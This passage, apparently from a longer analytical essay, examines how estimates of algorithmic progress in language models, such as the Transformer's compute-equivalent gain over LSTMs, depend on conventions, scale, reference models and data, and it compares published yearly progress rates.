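R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is compute, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible improvement, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. One recipe can therefore be faster than another, have a higher ceiling, or both.

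A difference in ceiling can make the compute-equivalent gain change abruptly. Suppose both recipes start at a pass rate of 20 percent and have B = 2. The old recipe has a ceiling of 50 percent and reaches its halfway point at 1,000 GPU-hours. The new one has a ceiling of 60 percent but needs 2,500 GPU-hours to reach its halfway point.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, old recipe | Pass rate, new recipe | Gain of the new recipe |
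|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 26% | 0.5x |
| 2,000 | 44% | 36% | 0.5x |
| 4,000 | 48% | 49% | 1.2x |
| 8,000 | 50% | 56% | undefined |

At 2,000 GPU-hours, the new recipe looks like a mistake. At 8,000, the old recipe couldn't match it with any amount of compute.

Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches and a higher limit on the length of the model's answers slowed early progress but led to better final performance. Other changes mainly affected speed. For example, one way of coordinating the processors reduced idle time, so training reached about the same final performance sooner. Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, not FLOP, so this counts as an efficiency gain even if the number of arithmetic operations stays the same.

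The value of a change also depended on the rest of the recipe. Calculating the model's final outputs with greater numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52 to 61 percent in an early recipe. Khatri and colleagues call their finished recipe ScaleRL. Removing the extra precision from it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt a larger mixture-of-experts model. When they removed the other components one at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed.

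The estimated ceilings are somewhat uncertain. Some of the early recipes became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so a low ceiling may partly reflect that instability rather than a limit on what a model can learn with the method. The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. For the largest run, an S-shaped curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 64.5 percent, close to the observed level, while a power law fitted to the same data predicted 100 percent.

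That run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours and followed the S-shaped prediction closely. This is good evidence that researchers can predict a stable recipe's performance at twice the compute, but little evidence that they can do so at a hundred times the compute. The difference matters because compute for reinforcement learning has grown quickly. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models alone.

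Much less is known about how gains change with scale in post-training than in pretraining. Khatri and colleagues leave open how reinforcement learning depends jointly on pretraining compute, model size and the number of training problems. They also leave for later work tasks that involve many actions or a long conversation, where success is harder to check than in mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth about a 10x increase in pretraining compute. Without similar estimates at several scales, we can't tell whether that gain is constant, growing or close to a ceiling.

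## Why can one insight be given several sizes?

Published estimates of the Transformer's gain range from about 7x to 352x. Some of the spread is measurement error, but much of it comes from researchers measuring different things.

### The Transformer's gains side by side

One figure in the table below comes from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020), who found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. Ho and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown, and this figure is probably the source of the 60x that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Ho and colleagues.

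| Estimate | Older method | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Performance measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | other architectures of the same date | 10^22 | loss | 6.6x |
| Ho and colleagues | other architectures of the same date | 10^25 | loss | 7.2x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM | 1.25 × 10^15 | loss | 7.9x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM | 3.4 × 10^16 | loss | 29x |
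| Sanderson and colleagues | convolutional ensembles | 3.3 × 10^18 to 2.3 × 10^19 | translation score | 20x to 50x |
| Hernandez and Brown | translation model of 2014 | a model of 2017 | translation score | 61x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM | about 3 × 10^18 | loss | 77x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM | 1.3 × 10^22 | loss | 352x |

Scale explains most of the rise from 7.9x to 352x, since Gundlach and colleagues used the same text and the same kind of LSTM throughout. It can't explain why Ho and colleagues' estimate for about 10^22 FLOP is 6.6x when Gundlach and colleagues' is 352x. In their statistical model, Ho and colleagues assume that the Transformer lowers reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, and they assign general improvement over time to a separate trend. Their 6.6x is therefore the Transformer's average advantage over other architectures of the same year,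 while the 352x is its extrapolated advantage over a design available in 2012.

The compute scale attached to a gain can also be ambiguous. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the first version of the LSTM results as 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Those are the Transformers' compute budgets, and the LSTMs would have needed about 6 × 10^15 and 8 × 10^17 FLOP to perform as well.

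### Whose budget stays fixed?

Asking for the gain "at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP" leaves open which of the two methods has that budget. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves show how much this can matter. With C for training compute, they are

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Retro Transformer: reducible loss = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have a reducible loss of 1.31. The Retro Transformer reaches that loss with 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, a gain of about 230x. If the Retro Transformer is instead trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its reducible loss is 0.81. The LSTM would need 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match that, which makes the gain about 1,400x.

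Both numbers are calculated from the published fits and don't appear in the paper. The constants in those fits are rounded, which matters over so long an extrapolation. If each curve's value in the middle of the measured range stays the same, rounding in the exponents could put the lower figure anywhere between about 210x and 260x, and the higher one between about 1,100x and 1,800x. The gap between the two conventions is much larger than the uncertainty from rounding.

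The larger gain is the smaller one raised to the power b/a, where b is the new method's exponent and a is the old one's. Here b/a is 1.33. When the exponents are equal, b/a is 1 and both conventions give the same number, so researchers who assumed parallel curves never had to say which method's budget they meant.

Gundlach and colleagues' formal definition holds the old method's budget fixed, but their published 352x fits the opposite convention. Correcting for the Kaplan rule multiplies that figure by a further 3.7 at this scale, to about 1,300x. This is close to the 1,400x that the opposite convention gives and far from the 230x that their formal definition gives.

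Both conventions are valid. A developer with an LSTM of that size could match its performance using a Transformer with 230 times less compute, while a developer with a Transformer of that size would need 1,400 times more compute to match it with an LSTM. Stating the loss at which the two methods are compared removes the ambiguity, because each method has exactly one compute budget for a given loss.

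### Compared with what?

Gundlach and colleagues show how much the reference algorithm matters by imagining a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that share the same design. Training compute grows from one model to the next at the pace of the largest real training runs. The models' gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their gain over dense Transformers stays at 2x.

The published figure of 63 percent comes entirely from scaling. If compute grows 4.2x a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite, the current fits imply growth of about 50 percent a year when the LSTM's budget follows that schedule and about 75 percent when the Transformer's does. The published figure lies between the two.

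A Transformer trained under the Kaplan rule gives a third answer. By the formula for that rule, the better division of compute makes the gain grow by about 20 percent a year as training runs increase from 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, and by about 75 percent a year as they increase from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP. Someone who saw only this series might conclude that research had sped up.

If the mixture-of-experts gain itself grows with compute, as Forethought argues, the 0 percent is too low. But Krajewski and colleagues' estimates imply that the gain would grow by only about 9 percent a year, far below 63 percent.

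The measured gain depends on the quality of the reference as well as its type. Gundlach and colleagues find that papers introducing an improvement report significantly larger gains than later papers that include it in a comparison. For rotary position encoding, they cite an earlier estimate of 10 to 30 percent, which is lower than both their own estimate and that of Sanderson and colleagues. They also cite a finding that an inefficient tokenizer raises training costs by 68 percent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this figure compares good practice with using a tokenizer built for English on many languages, a choice few developers would have considered.

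Sanderson and colleagues report several comparisons for mixture-of-experts models, and the results depend heavily on the model used as the baseline. One mixture-of-experts model matched the dense LLaMA 2 7B with 40 percent of the compute, a gain of 2.5x. Another, the Switch Transformer, trained about seven times as fast as a dense model that used the same compute per token. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, a ratio of 11x. Sanderson and colleagues prefer the 7x figure because DeepSeek-V3 also differed from Llama in its chips and in several other algorithms.

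### Components that interact

Gundlach and colleagues tested the usual assumption that gains multiply, using the four components that separate the Modern Transformer from the Retro Transformer. The components' separate gains multiply to 3.55x, but the measured gain of the Modern Transformer over the Retro Transformer is only 1.33x. When the step from the LSTM is included, the product is 21.7x and the measured gain is 7.9x.

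They explain the shortfall by analogy with a Model T engine, which might perform worse in an otherwise modern car than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Likewise, reverting one component of a modern Transformer to its older version may do extra damage because the remaining components work best with the newer one. Reverting all four restores a set of components that suited one another.

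This affects the credit for each part. In a hypothetical example, adding a new normalization to an old model gives no gain, adding a new position encoding gives 1.25x, and adding both gives 2x.

| How to assign credit | Normalization | Position encoding | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add normalization first, then encoding | 1x | 2x | 2x |
| Add encoding first, then normalization | 1.6x | 1.25x | 2x |
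| Remove each from the finished model | 1.6x | 2x | 3.2x |
| Add each separately to the old model | 1x | 1.25x | 1.25x |
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 1.26x | 1.58x | 2x |

Normalization gives no gain if it is added first and a 1.6x gain if it is added second. Ablations measure every component as though it had been added last, so when components help one another, each ablation counts the shared benefit again. Adding each component separately to the old model leaves the shared benefit out. Gundlach and colleagues call the gains "sub-multiplicative", but in this example the product of the separate gains is too high when they are measured by ablation and too low when they are measured by addition.

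The interaction in their data may also be weaker than the gap between 3.55x and 1.33x suggests. The 1.33x comes from fitted scaling curves, but when they compared individual training curves, the Modern Transformer's gain over the Retro version was 2.7x. The four separate gains also come from individual runs, so 2.7x seems the fairer comparison with 3.55x. Multiplying the separate gains then overstates the total by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.7. The LSTM comparison adds little independent evidence, because its predicted gain of 21.7x includes the same 3.55x. Replacing the 3.55x with 1.33x lowers the prediction to about 8x, almost exactly what they measured.

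### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value of a component, a measure from cooperative game theory, is its average gain across every order in which the components could be added, so no single order has to be chosen. For gains that multiply, the average is over logarithms, which gives the 1.26x and 1.58x in the table. The components' credits always combine to the true total.

Calculating Shapley values takes many experiments. Four components can be added in 24 orders, which involve 16 different versions of the model. Experiments like Gundlach and colleagues' cover only six of these: the finished model, four models with one component reverted, and one with all four reverted. They therefore can't determine the Shapley values.

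Some versions also can't exist, because rotary encoding works inside attention and an LSTM without attention has nowhere to put it. If only feasible orders count, attention must always come before rotary encoding, and this tends to shift credit toward rotary encoding when the two help each other. Adam helps Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the best LSTMs used plain SGD or another optimizer called RMSProp. The gain from using Adam with a Transformer could likewise be credited to the optimizer, to the architecture, or partly to each.

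Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide progress between broader causes, so the result doesn't depend on the order in which the causes are considered. For the step from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 Transformer, they attributed 79 percent of the improvement to larger models and about 21 percent to better algorithms. Their performance measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Averaging reductions in the loss itself, rather than in perplexity, could give different shares.

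The Shapley value is even-handed, but it suits few practical decisions. A developer considering removing a component wants to know its value in the finished model, and a historian may want to know what it added when people first adopted it. The Shapley value measures neither, because it averages a component's contribution over orders of adoption that nobody followed.

### Loss, test scores and new abilities

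The same advantage can look modest or enormous depending on the unit. By the fitted curves above, the Retro Transformer's reducible loss is 16 percent lower than that of an LSTM trained with the same compute at 10^16 FLOP, and 38 percent lower at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The advantage a little more than doubles when measured as a reduction in loss, but it grows from 14x to 1,400x when measured as a compute-equivalent gain with the Transformer's budget fixed.

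Loss measures some improvements poorly or not at all. Loss per token isn't comparable between models with different tokenizers, since a model that predicts longer pieces of text has a harder task at each step. Gundlach and colleagues therefore left tokenizers out of their total, although they mention loss per byte as an alternative. The gain from better training text is also hard to measure, because loss depends on the text that researchers test on. The creators of one filtered dataset claimed a 10x gain for it, while Gundlach and colleagues point out that most common web datasets in the same study were within 3x of one another.

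Estimates of yearly progress differ in the same way. Ho and colleagues' estimate, based on the compute needed to reach a given loss, is about 3x a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures how quickly the compute needed for an already achieved level of capability falls. Its headline figure is 60x a year, though the median of its fitted slopes is 16x. Compute for a given loss and compute for a given capability can fall at different rates because developers now choose data and training methods to improve particular abilities.

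Post-training makes it harder to give an insight a single size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and from automatically checked answers among changes that "are not really quantifiable" as efficiency. A commenter on the earlier version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, argued that these changes can be quantified, since a small model with such training can match a larger one without it. The commenter added that reinforcement learning on checked answers had made possible advanced mathematics and programming that were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

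The two positions are compatible. The improvement has a finite gain on tasks that the old method can do with enough compute, and an undefined or unmeasurable gain on the rest. Reporting only the first kind of task understates the improvement, but calling it "infinite" because of the second kind doesn't help anyone compare it with a 2x improvement in pretraining.

### What belongs to the insight?

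The 2017 Transformer combined attention with feed-forward layers, normalization, position encodings and a particular learning-rate schedule. Some translation systems had already added attention to recurrent networks, so the new idea could be either removing recurrence or the whole working combination.

The size of the gain depends on what is called "the Transformer", even with the scale, the LSTM and the convention about budgets held constant, and people could reasonably use the name for any of the following four cases. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for the Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues' gain is 352x for the early design under the Kaplan rule and about 1,400x for the same design with compute well divided. Adding the four later components, which together count as a constant 1.33x, raises the gain to about 1,900x. Using the Modern Transformer's own fitted curve instead gives about 3,600x.

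Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters count all progress that doesn't come from compute as algorithmic, although much of it comes from better data. He says his argument is based on experience and gives no detailed evidence, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can't separate better data from better use of data.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600x the $73 it costs to train nanochat. The essay offers a guess at the breakdown: 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering optimizations and 8x from better data. On that guess, the algorithmic gain is 5x if only learning algorithms count, 12.5x if the optimizations count too,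 and 100x if the data is also included.

An insight's size also depends on which resource researchers count. FlashAttention, a way of computing attention with less movement of data in memory, made some training setups about three times as fast without reducing the number of operations, so its gain is about 3x in time but 1x in FLOP. For sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, Sanderson and colleagues get 4.8x by multiplying a twofold saving in parameters by a 2.4-fold saving in time per step. But the time per step already reflects the number of parameters, so they seem to count part of the saving twice.

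Engineering work can also be counted twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company whose chips run at 60 percent of their top speed. It buys more chips, which are harder to coordinate, and the rate drops to 40 percent until its engineers bring it back to 60. The company could call this a 1.5x algorithmic gain. An outsider would see more chips running at the same 60 percent, and would already have counted the extra chips as growth in compute.

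Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, gives perhaps the widest range of sizes for a single idea. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and took 3 percent of its training compute. That is a gain of about 33x if we ignore the small loss of capability. But the small model needed the larger one as its teacher, and training both took 103 percent of the original compute, which is no gain. If ten small models shared the teacher, each would account for 13 percent, a gain of about 8x.

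### Logarithms or plain shares?

Total progress is a product of factors, so an insight's share of it also depends on how one chooses to divide that product. Gundlach and colleagues' current total for progress up to 2023 is 3,360x, and the step from the LSTM to the Kaplan-rule Transformer contributes a factor of 352x.

The Transformer's 352-fold gain is the largest factor in the 3,360-fold total. Its share is about 10 percent by simple division and 72 percent by logarithms, log(352)/log(3,360). Logarithms suit gains that multiply, because the shares add up to 100 percent and don't depend on the order of the gains. The Transformer's share of the plain increase in effective compute varies with when it arrives. If it came first, it would raise effective compute from 1 unit to 352, about 10 percent of the final increase. If it came last, it would raise effective compute from 9.5 units to 3,360,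 more than 99 percent of the increase.

Log shares can confuse readers who don't expect them. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues attributed "2,700×" of a total 6,930× gain to scale-dependent changes and called this 89 percent. That is the log share, while the plain ratio of the two numbers is 39 percent.

A log share is also uncertain because both of its parts are. Ho and colleagues attribute about 20 percent of nine years of progress to the Transformer, dividing the logarithm of its 7x gain by the logarithm of the total 20,000x gain. Their confidence interval for the Transformer's gain runs from 3.3x to 45.7x, which gives a share between 12 and 39 percent. The share would fall if researchers found more improvements to include in the total, even if the Transformer's own gain stayed the same.

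### What a statement of size has to specify

A claim about the size of an insight has a definite meaning only if it gives:

- the old method, including its other components and how well researchers tuned it
- the new method, and which accompanying changes belong to it
- the performance measure, the test data and the level of performance at which the two methods meet
- the compute that each method uses to reach that level, and whether anyone trained models at those scales
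- the resource counted, such as FLOP, time or money, and whether it includes teacher models
- for a share of progress, the list of improvements in the total and the rule for dividing it.

Gundlach and colleagues' smallest figure can meet most of these conditions, while the statement "The Transformer was a 352x improvement" meets almost none. On web text in 128-token passages, a tuned single-layer LSTM needs about 10^16 FLOP to reach a loss of 5.3, and the Modern Transformer needs 7.9 times less, according to curves fitted to runs near those scales.

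One could argue that an insight does have a natural size, which is its gain at the largest training scale of the day. Developers spend the most money at that scale, and it produces the most capable models. This is the right number for a company choosing a method for its next large run.

It works badly as a definition of an insight's size. The Transformer would have been a 77x insight in 2017 and a 352x insight in 2023, although the idea hadn't changed. On the fitted curves, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in the compute used for the largest training run, so any estimate of how much the Transformer's inventors achieved would need revising whenever that run got bigger.

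At a fixed scale, the gain still depends on the other choices. At 10^25 FLOP, Ho and colleagues' gain is 7.2x. Extending Gundlach and colleagues' curves to the same scale gives about 1,200x with the LSTM's budget fixed and about 12,000x with the Retro Transformer's budget fixed. The 12,000x figure implies an LSTM trained with around 10^29 FLOP, about a trillion times the compute of the largest one they trained. They also found that, even at the scale of 2023, changing the gap between the LSTM's and Transformer's exponents by 25 percent either way moved their total gain from 3,360x to 485x or 35,860x. The gain matters most to developers at the largest scale, where researchers are least able to measure it.

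Comparing the Transformer with an unimproved LSTM at that scale probably overstates how much compute the Transformer has saved the field. Without the Transformer, developers probably would not have kept using a single-layer LSTM from 2012 while their budgets grew a million-fold. They would have tried to improve it, as researchers later did with some success in xLSTM.

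## Did measured progress come from new ideas or from scaling old ones?

The best-known figure for algorithmic progress is Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months. If the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with compute, developers could have produced much of this trend by training larger Transformers rather than by continually finding better methods. It is also possible that the training text improved more than the methods did.

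### How Ho and colleagues measured the trend

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard test texts. Two consist of Wikipedia articles, and the third, the Penn Treebank, of newspaper text. They needed each model's score, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text, and had all four for 231 of the models.

They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss and let each parameter and each token become more effective over time:

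loss = A/(N × e^(g×t))^α + B/(D × e^(h×t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly growth rates of efficiency for parameters (N) and tokens (D). They left out the irreducible loss because their data gave a poor estimate of it, and found that omitting it made little difference to the result.

Compute is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D), so if the effectiveness of parameters grows at rate g and that of tokens at rate h, effective compute grows at rate g + h. For example, if parameters become twice as effective every 24 months and tokens every 12 months, effective compute grows 2 × 4 = 8 times in 24 months, which means it doubles every eight months.

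The actual fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Differences in halving time compound, so the total gain over nine years would be about 190x at 14.3 months and about 17,000,000x at 4.5 months. The 22,000x for 2014 to 2023 lies between them.

In this formula, efficiency depends only on the date, so two models published on the same day count as equally efficient, even if one is a university's small LSTM and the other is OpenAI's largest Transformer. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time. These explained 88 to 91 percent of the variation in results left out of the fit, compared with about 91 percent for the main version, so we can't tell from their data whether better methods shifted the loss curve or made it steeper.

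### How one change can look like yearly progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagines that developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute until 2025. If the Transformer's gain is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, he argues, Ho and colleagues' method would show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018. That is 39 percent a year (Byrnes gives 50 percent), even though nobody in the example improved an algorithm in those years.

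A small invented dataset shows how this can happen. As in the earlier example, the old method has an exponent of 0.06, the new one has an exponent of 0.08, and their curves meet at 10^16 FLOP. In 2017, researchers train two models with the old method, using 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP. In 2023, they train two with the new method. An analyst then fits a single exponent and a single yearly rate of progress to all four results.

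| Compute of the two 2023 models (FLOP) | Apparent gain, 2017 to 2023 | Apparent progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 and 10^18 | 1.9x | 12% |
| 10^18 and 10^20 | 3.7x | 25% |
| 10^20 and 10^22 | 7.2x | 39% |

The new method is the same in every row, but the apparent rate of progress more than triples as the 2023 models get larger. The analyst has fitted one exponent to two curves with different slopes, so part of the difference in slope is counted as yearly progress.

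If all four models used the new method, the analyst would find no progress, because the later models would be no better than the earlier ones at the same compute. The effect appears only when the data mix architectures, as Ho and colleagues' data do, with 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. When they estimated the trend from the other models alone, the halving time was 8.8 months, close to the main estimate, but the confidence interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the result was also compatible with algorithms getting worse. We can't tell from these data how much of the eight-month trend comes from the Transformer's growing advantage.

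### Laboratories choose how much to scale

Whitfill (2025) also points out, in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, that some laboratories have better methods than others in the same year, and that a laboratory may decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well its methods work in small tests. An analyst who knows a model's size, date and loss, but not the quality of its developer's methods, can therefore attribute the loss to the wrong cause.

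The error can make the estimated rate of progress too low or too high. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the analyst attributes some of the gains from methods to data, and the estimate is too low. But a laboratory with better methods may be able to beat its competitors with less data. The analyst then underestimates the effect of data, and the estimate is too high.

Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study, setting the true rate of progress at 45 percent a year. When the correlation between data and the hidden quality of methods was 0.5, the estimated rate was 16.5 percent a year, and when it was −0.5, the estimate was 93 percent. The size of the error depends on how much methods vary between laboratories, and he had to assume that variation.

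He also gives a reason to suspect that the estimate is too high. Ho and colleagues' exponent for data is about 0.04, while experiments that hold the methods fixed give about 0.37. They estimate the rate of progress by dividing the effect of a year by the effect of data, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to model size, the 22,000x figure would shrink to about 3x.

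A ninefold correction is hard to believe. Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss, so their exponents describe the total loss, while the experimental exponents describe only the reducible part. This omission makes the effects of data and time both look smaller, and the two errors largely cancel in the ratio. It probably explains some of the gap between 0.04 and 0.37 without implying any error in the rate. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and notes that the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Still, Anson Ho, first author of the original study, wrote in an Epoch AI essay that Whitfill's argument was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

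### Rebuilding the total from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000x gain by combining individual improvements. At small scales, the improvements they tested and those they found in the literature came to less than 100x combined. They then extrapolated each gain to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical training budget in 2023.

| Step | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Log share of the total |
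|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer under the Kaplan rule | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and later Transformer components | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The first two gains grow with compute, and together they make up 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a log scale. The total gain is smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000x by a factor of 6.5.

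A little over half of the total gain was available as soon as developers adopted the Transformer, so scaling did not produce 88 percent of the progress. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was already 77x at the typical compute of 2017, which is 53 percent of the log total. Growth from 77x to 352x adds another 19 percent. The Chinchilla correction, worth almost nothing at the scale of 2017, adds 16 percent. These last two gains, about a third of the total, came from training the Transformer with more compute and, eventually, dividing that compute better.

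Even this split depends on the starting point. At the smallest scale that Gundlach and colleagues compared, the Transformer's gain was about 8x, roughly a quarter of the log total. Counting only that 8x as the idea's contribution would attribute most of the 77x to scaling as well. But without the idea, there would have been no gain for scaling to increase. When an improvement's gain depends on compute, the idea and the scaling produce it together, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide it between them.

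The 6.5x gap is less informative than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues treat the 22,000x as progress from 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023. A halving time of 8.4 months over the full eleven years would give about 54,000x and widen the gap to 16x. But Ho and colleagues' confidence interval easily includes 3,360x, so there may be no gap.

The two totals also measure somewhat different things. Ho and colleagues estimate a trend across published models, while Gundlach and colleagues compare one modern design with an LSTM that nobody trained near that scale. Epoch AI sees no clean way to compare them directly, but considers the reconstruction a plausible explanation for such high estimates of progress.

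### How fragile is the reconstruction?

Most of the uncertainty comes from the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents. The curves fit the data closely, with 95 percent intervals of at most ±0.001 on the exponents, but those intervals don't reflect doubts about how well the LSTM was tuned.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore varied the difference by 25 percent in either direction. This gives a range of 485x to 35,860x, assuming the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP stays fixed. The reconstruction would fall short of the 22,000x by a factor of 45 at the low end and exceed it at the high end.

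They also tried changing the exponent without keeping any measured loss fixed, which gave totals from 17x to 2.16 million x. This range is too pessimistic because the change also alters the predicted loss at the scales where they trained models, so many of the curves in that range contradict the experiments.

The scale-dependent share varies much less than the total. If the other improvements still contribute 2.6x, the share is 85 percent when the total is 485x and 91 percent when it is 35,860x. The share would be higher if the mixture-of-experts gain, which Gundlach and colleagues assumed to be constant, also grows with compute. It would be lower if they missed many improvements whose gains are constant.

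The paper's revision had a similar effect. It lowered the estimate of the Transformer's gain, which halved the total from 6,930x and widened the gap from 3.2x to 6.5x, but the scale-dependent share barely changed.

Byrnes had found the original match suspicious because the reconstruction leaves out methods that let models handle long texts, and those methods should account for some of the measured progress. The current version leaves more of that progress unexplained, so they could account for more of it. Alex Fogelson, one of the paper's authors, replied to a similar doubt that the main findings would hold even if the total were ten times too high or too low. He is right about the direction of the effect, since any difference in exponents makes the measured gain depend on scale. But the claim that scaling accounts for most historical progress needs more than a small difference, so it depends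 on the extrapolation.

### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues for the importance of better data mainly by comparing two families of open models, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3. According to Millidge, their architectures and training methods are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better because its developers used more data and chose it to suit the abilities they wanted. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and test-style questions.

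He argues that this kind of progress is easy to miss because separating the effect of data from that of scale would require training a model as large as GPT-4 on data of GPT-3's quality, which nobody does. He also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which produce and label it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes that most of it came from large AI laboratories.

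The Qwen3 comparison is suggestive but not controlled. Qwen3 was trained on more text, which takes more compute, so part of its advantage is ordinary scaling. Laboratories' spending on data shows that they expect it to be valuable, but not how much compute it saves.

A commenter on Millidge's essay pointed out that Ho and colleagues' 22,000x figure comes from loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text. Training on thousands of worked mathematics problems could greatly improve a model's score on a mathematics test but hardly change how well it predicts a Wikipedia article. Millidge's explanation, better data, therefore accounts for recent gains on tests more convincingly than it accounts for the eight-month trend, though better data may have contributed to that trend too.

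### Old and new methods on old and new data

As a direct test, Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. In September 2026, two researchers published a very similar experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and settings) and one public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest text collection was OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the web.

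They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP and the same tokenizer throughout. Because the models learned from different text, the researchers compared them by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by their loss.

At 10^19 FLOP, changing the data gave a 12.0x gain and changing the recipe gave a 3.7x gain. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. The 3.7x gain from the recipe is broadly in line with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that later changes to the Transformer gave small gains.

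The researchers concluded that improvements to the recipe and the data were mostly independent. Modeling each score as a contribution from the recipe plus a contribution from the data explained 88 percent of the variation. But the compute gains don't multiply. The separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x have a product of 44x, while the joint gain was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Treating the separate gains as independent multipliers would overstate the total about threefold.

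It is also unclear how the result extends to larger models. The largest runs used less than a thousandth of the typical compute of 2023, and there are reasons for the balance to shift in both directions:

- Some changes to recipes mainly keep very large runs stable, so their benefit would not appear in small ones.
- Mixture-of-experts models, whose gains may grow with compute, were not part of the comparison.
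- Strict filtering may help small models more than large ones.
- The experiment left out expert-written and artificially generated data, on which laboratories now spend heavily.

The researchers acknowledge the problem of scale and don't claim that data mattered more than model design at the frontier. Their comparison starts in 2019, after the switch to the Transformer, so it can't test whether the Transformer caused most of the earlier progress.

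### How fast is progress now?

Estimates of the yearly rate differ a lot, partly because they hold different things fixed.

| Estimate | Level held fixed | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | loss | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Gundlach and colleagues' total, averaged over 2012 to 2023 | loss | 2.1x | 1.8x to 2.6x |
| Experiment with recipes and data, 2019 to 2025 | test scores | 1.6x | 1.5x to 1.7x |
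| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | capability score | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | capability score | 16x | 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI's best guess | capability, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The ranges mean different things. Gundlach and colleagues' range reflects only the 25 percent change in the exponent difference, and the experiment's range reflects only random variation between runs. MIRI's range surrounds its overall guess of 20x rather than the median of 16x. The range for Ho and colleagues' estimate comes from their original paper, and Epoch AI reports a much wider one, 1.5x to 64x, based on updated data.

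Several sources repeat a figure of around 3x, but they provide little independent support for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x a year, based on a single 2024 study. That range closely matches Ho and colleagues' original interval.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines Ho and colleagues' estimate with one based on the price of using models. For open models, the price of reaching a given test score has fallen about 3x a year after accounting for cheaper hardware. The paper treats the similarity of the two rates as agreement, but Byrnes argues that they have different causes. In his view, the price of using models falls mainly because of distillation from ever better large models, so the decline is weak evidence about the compute needed to train the best ones.

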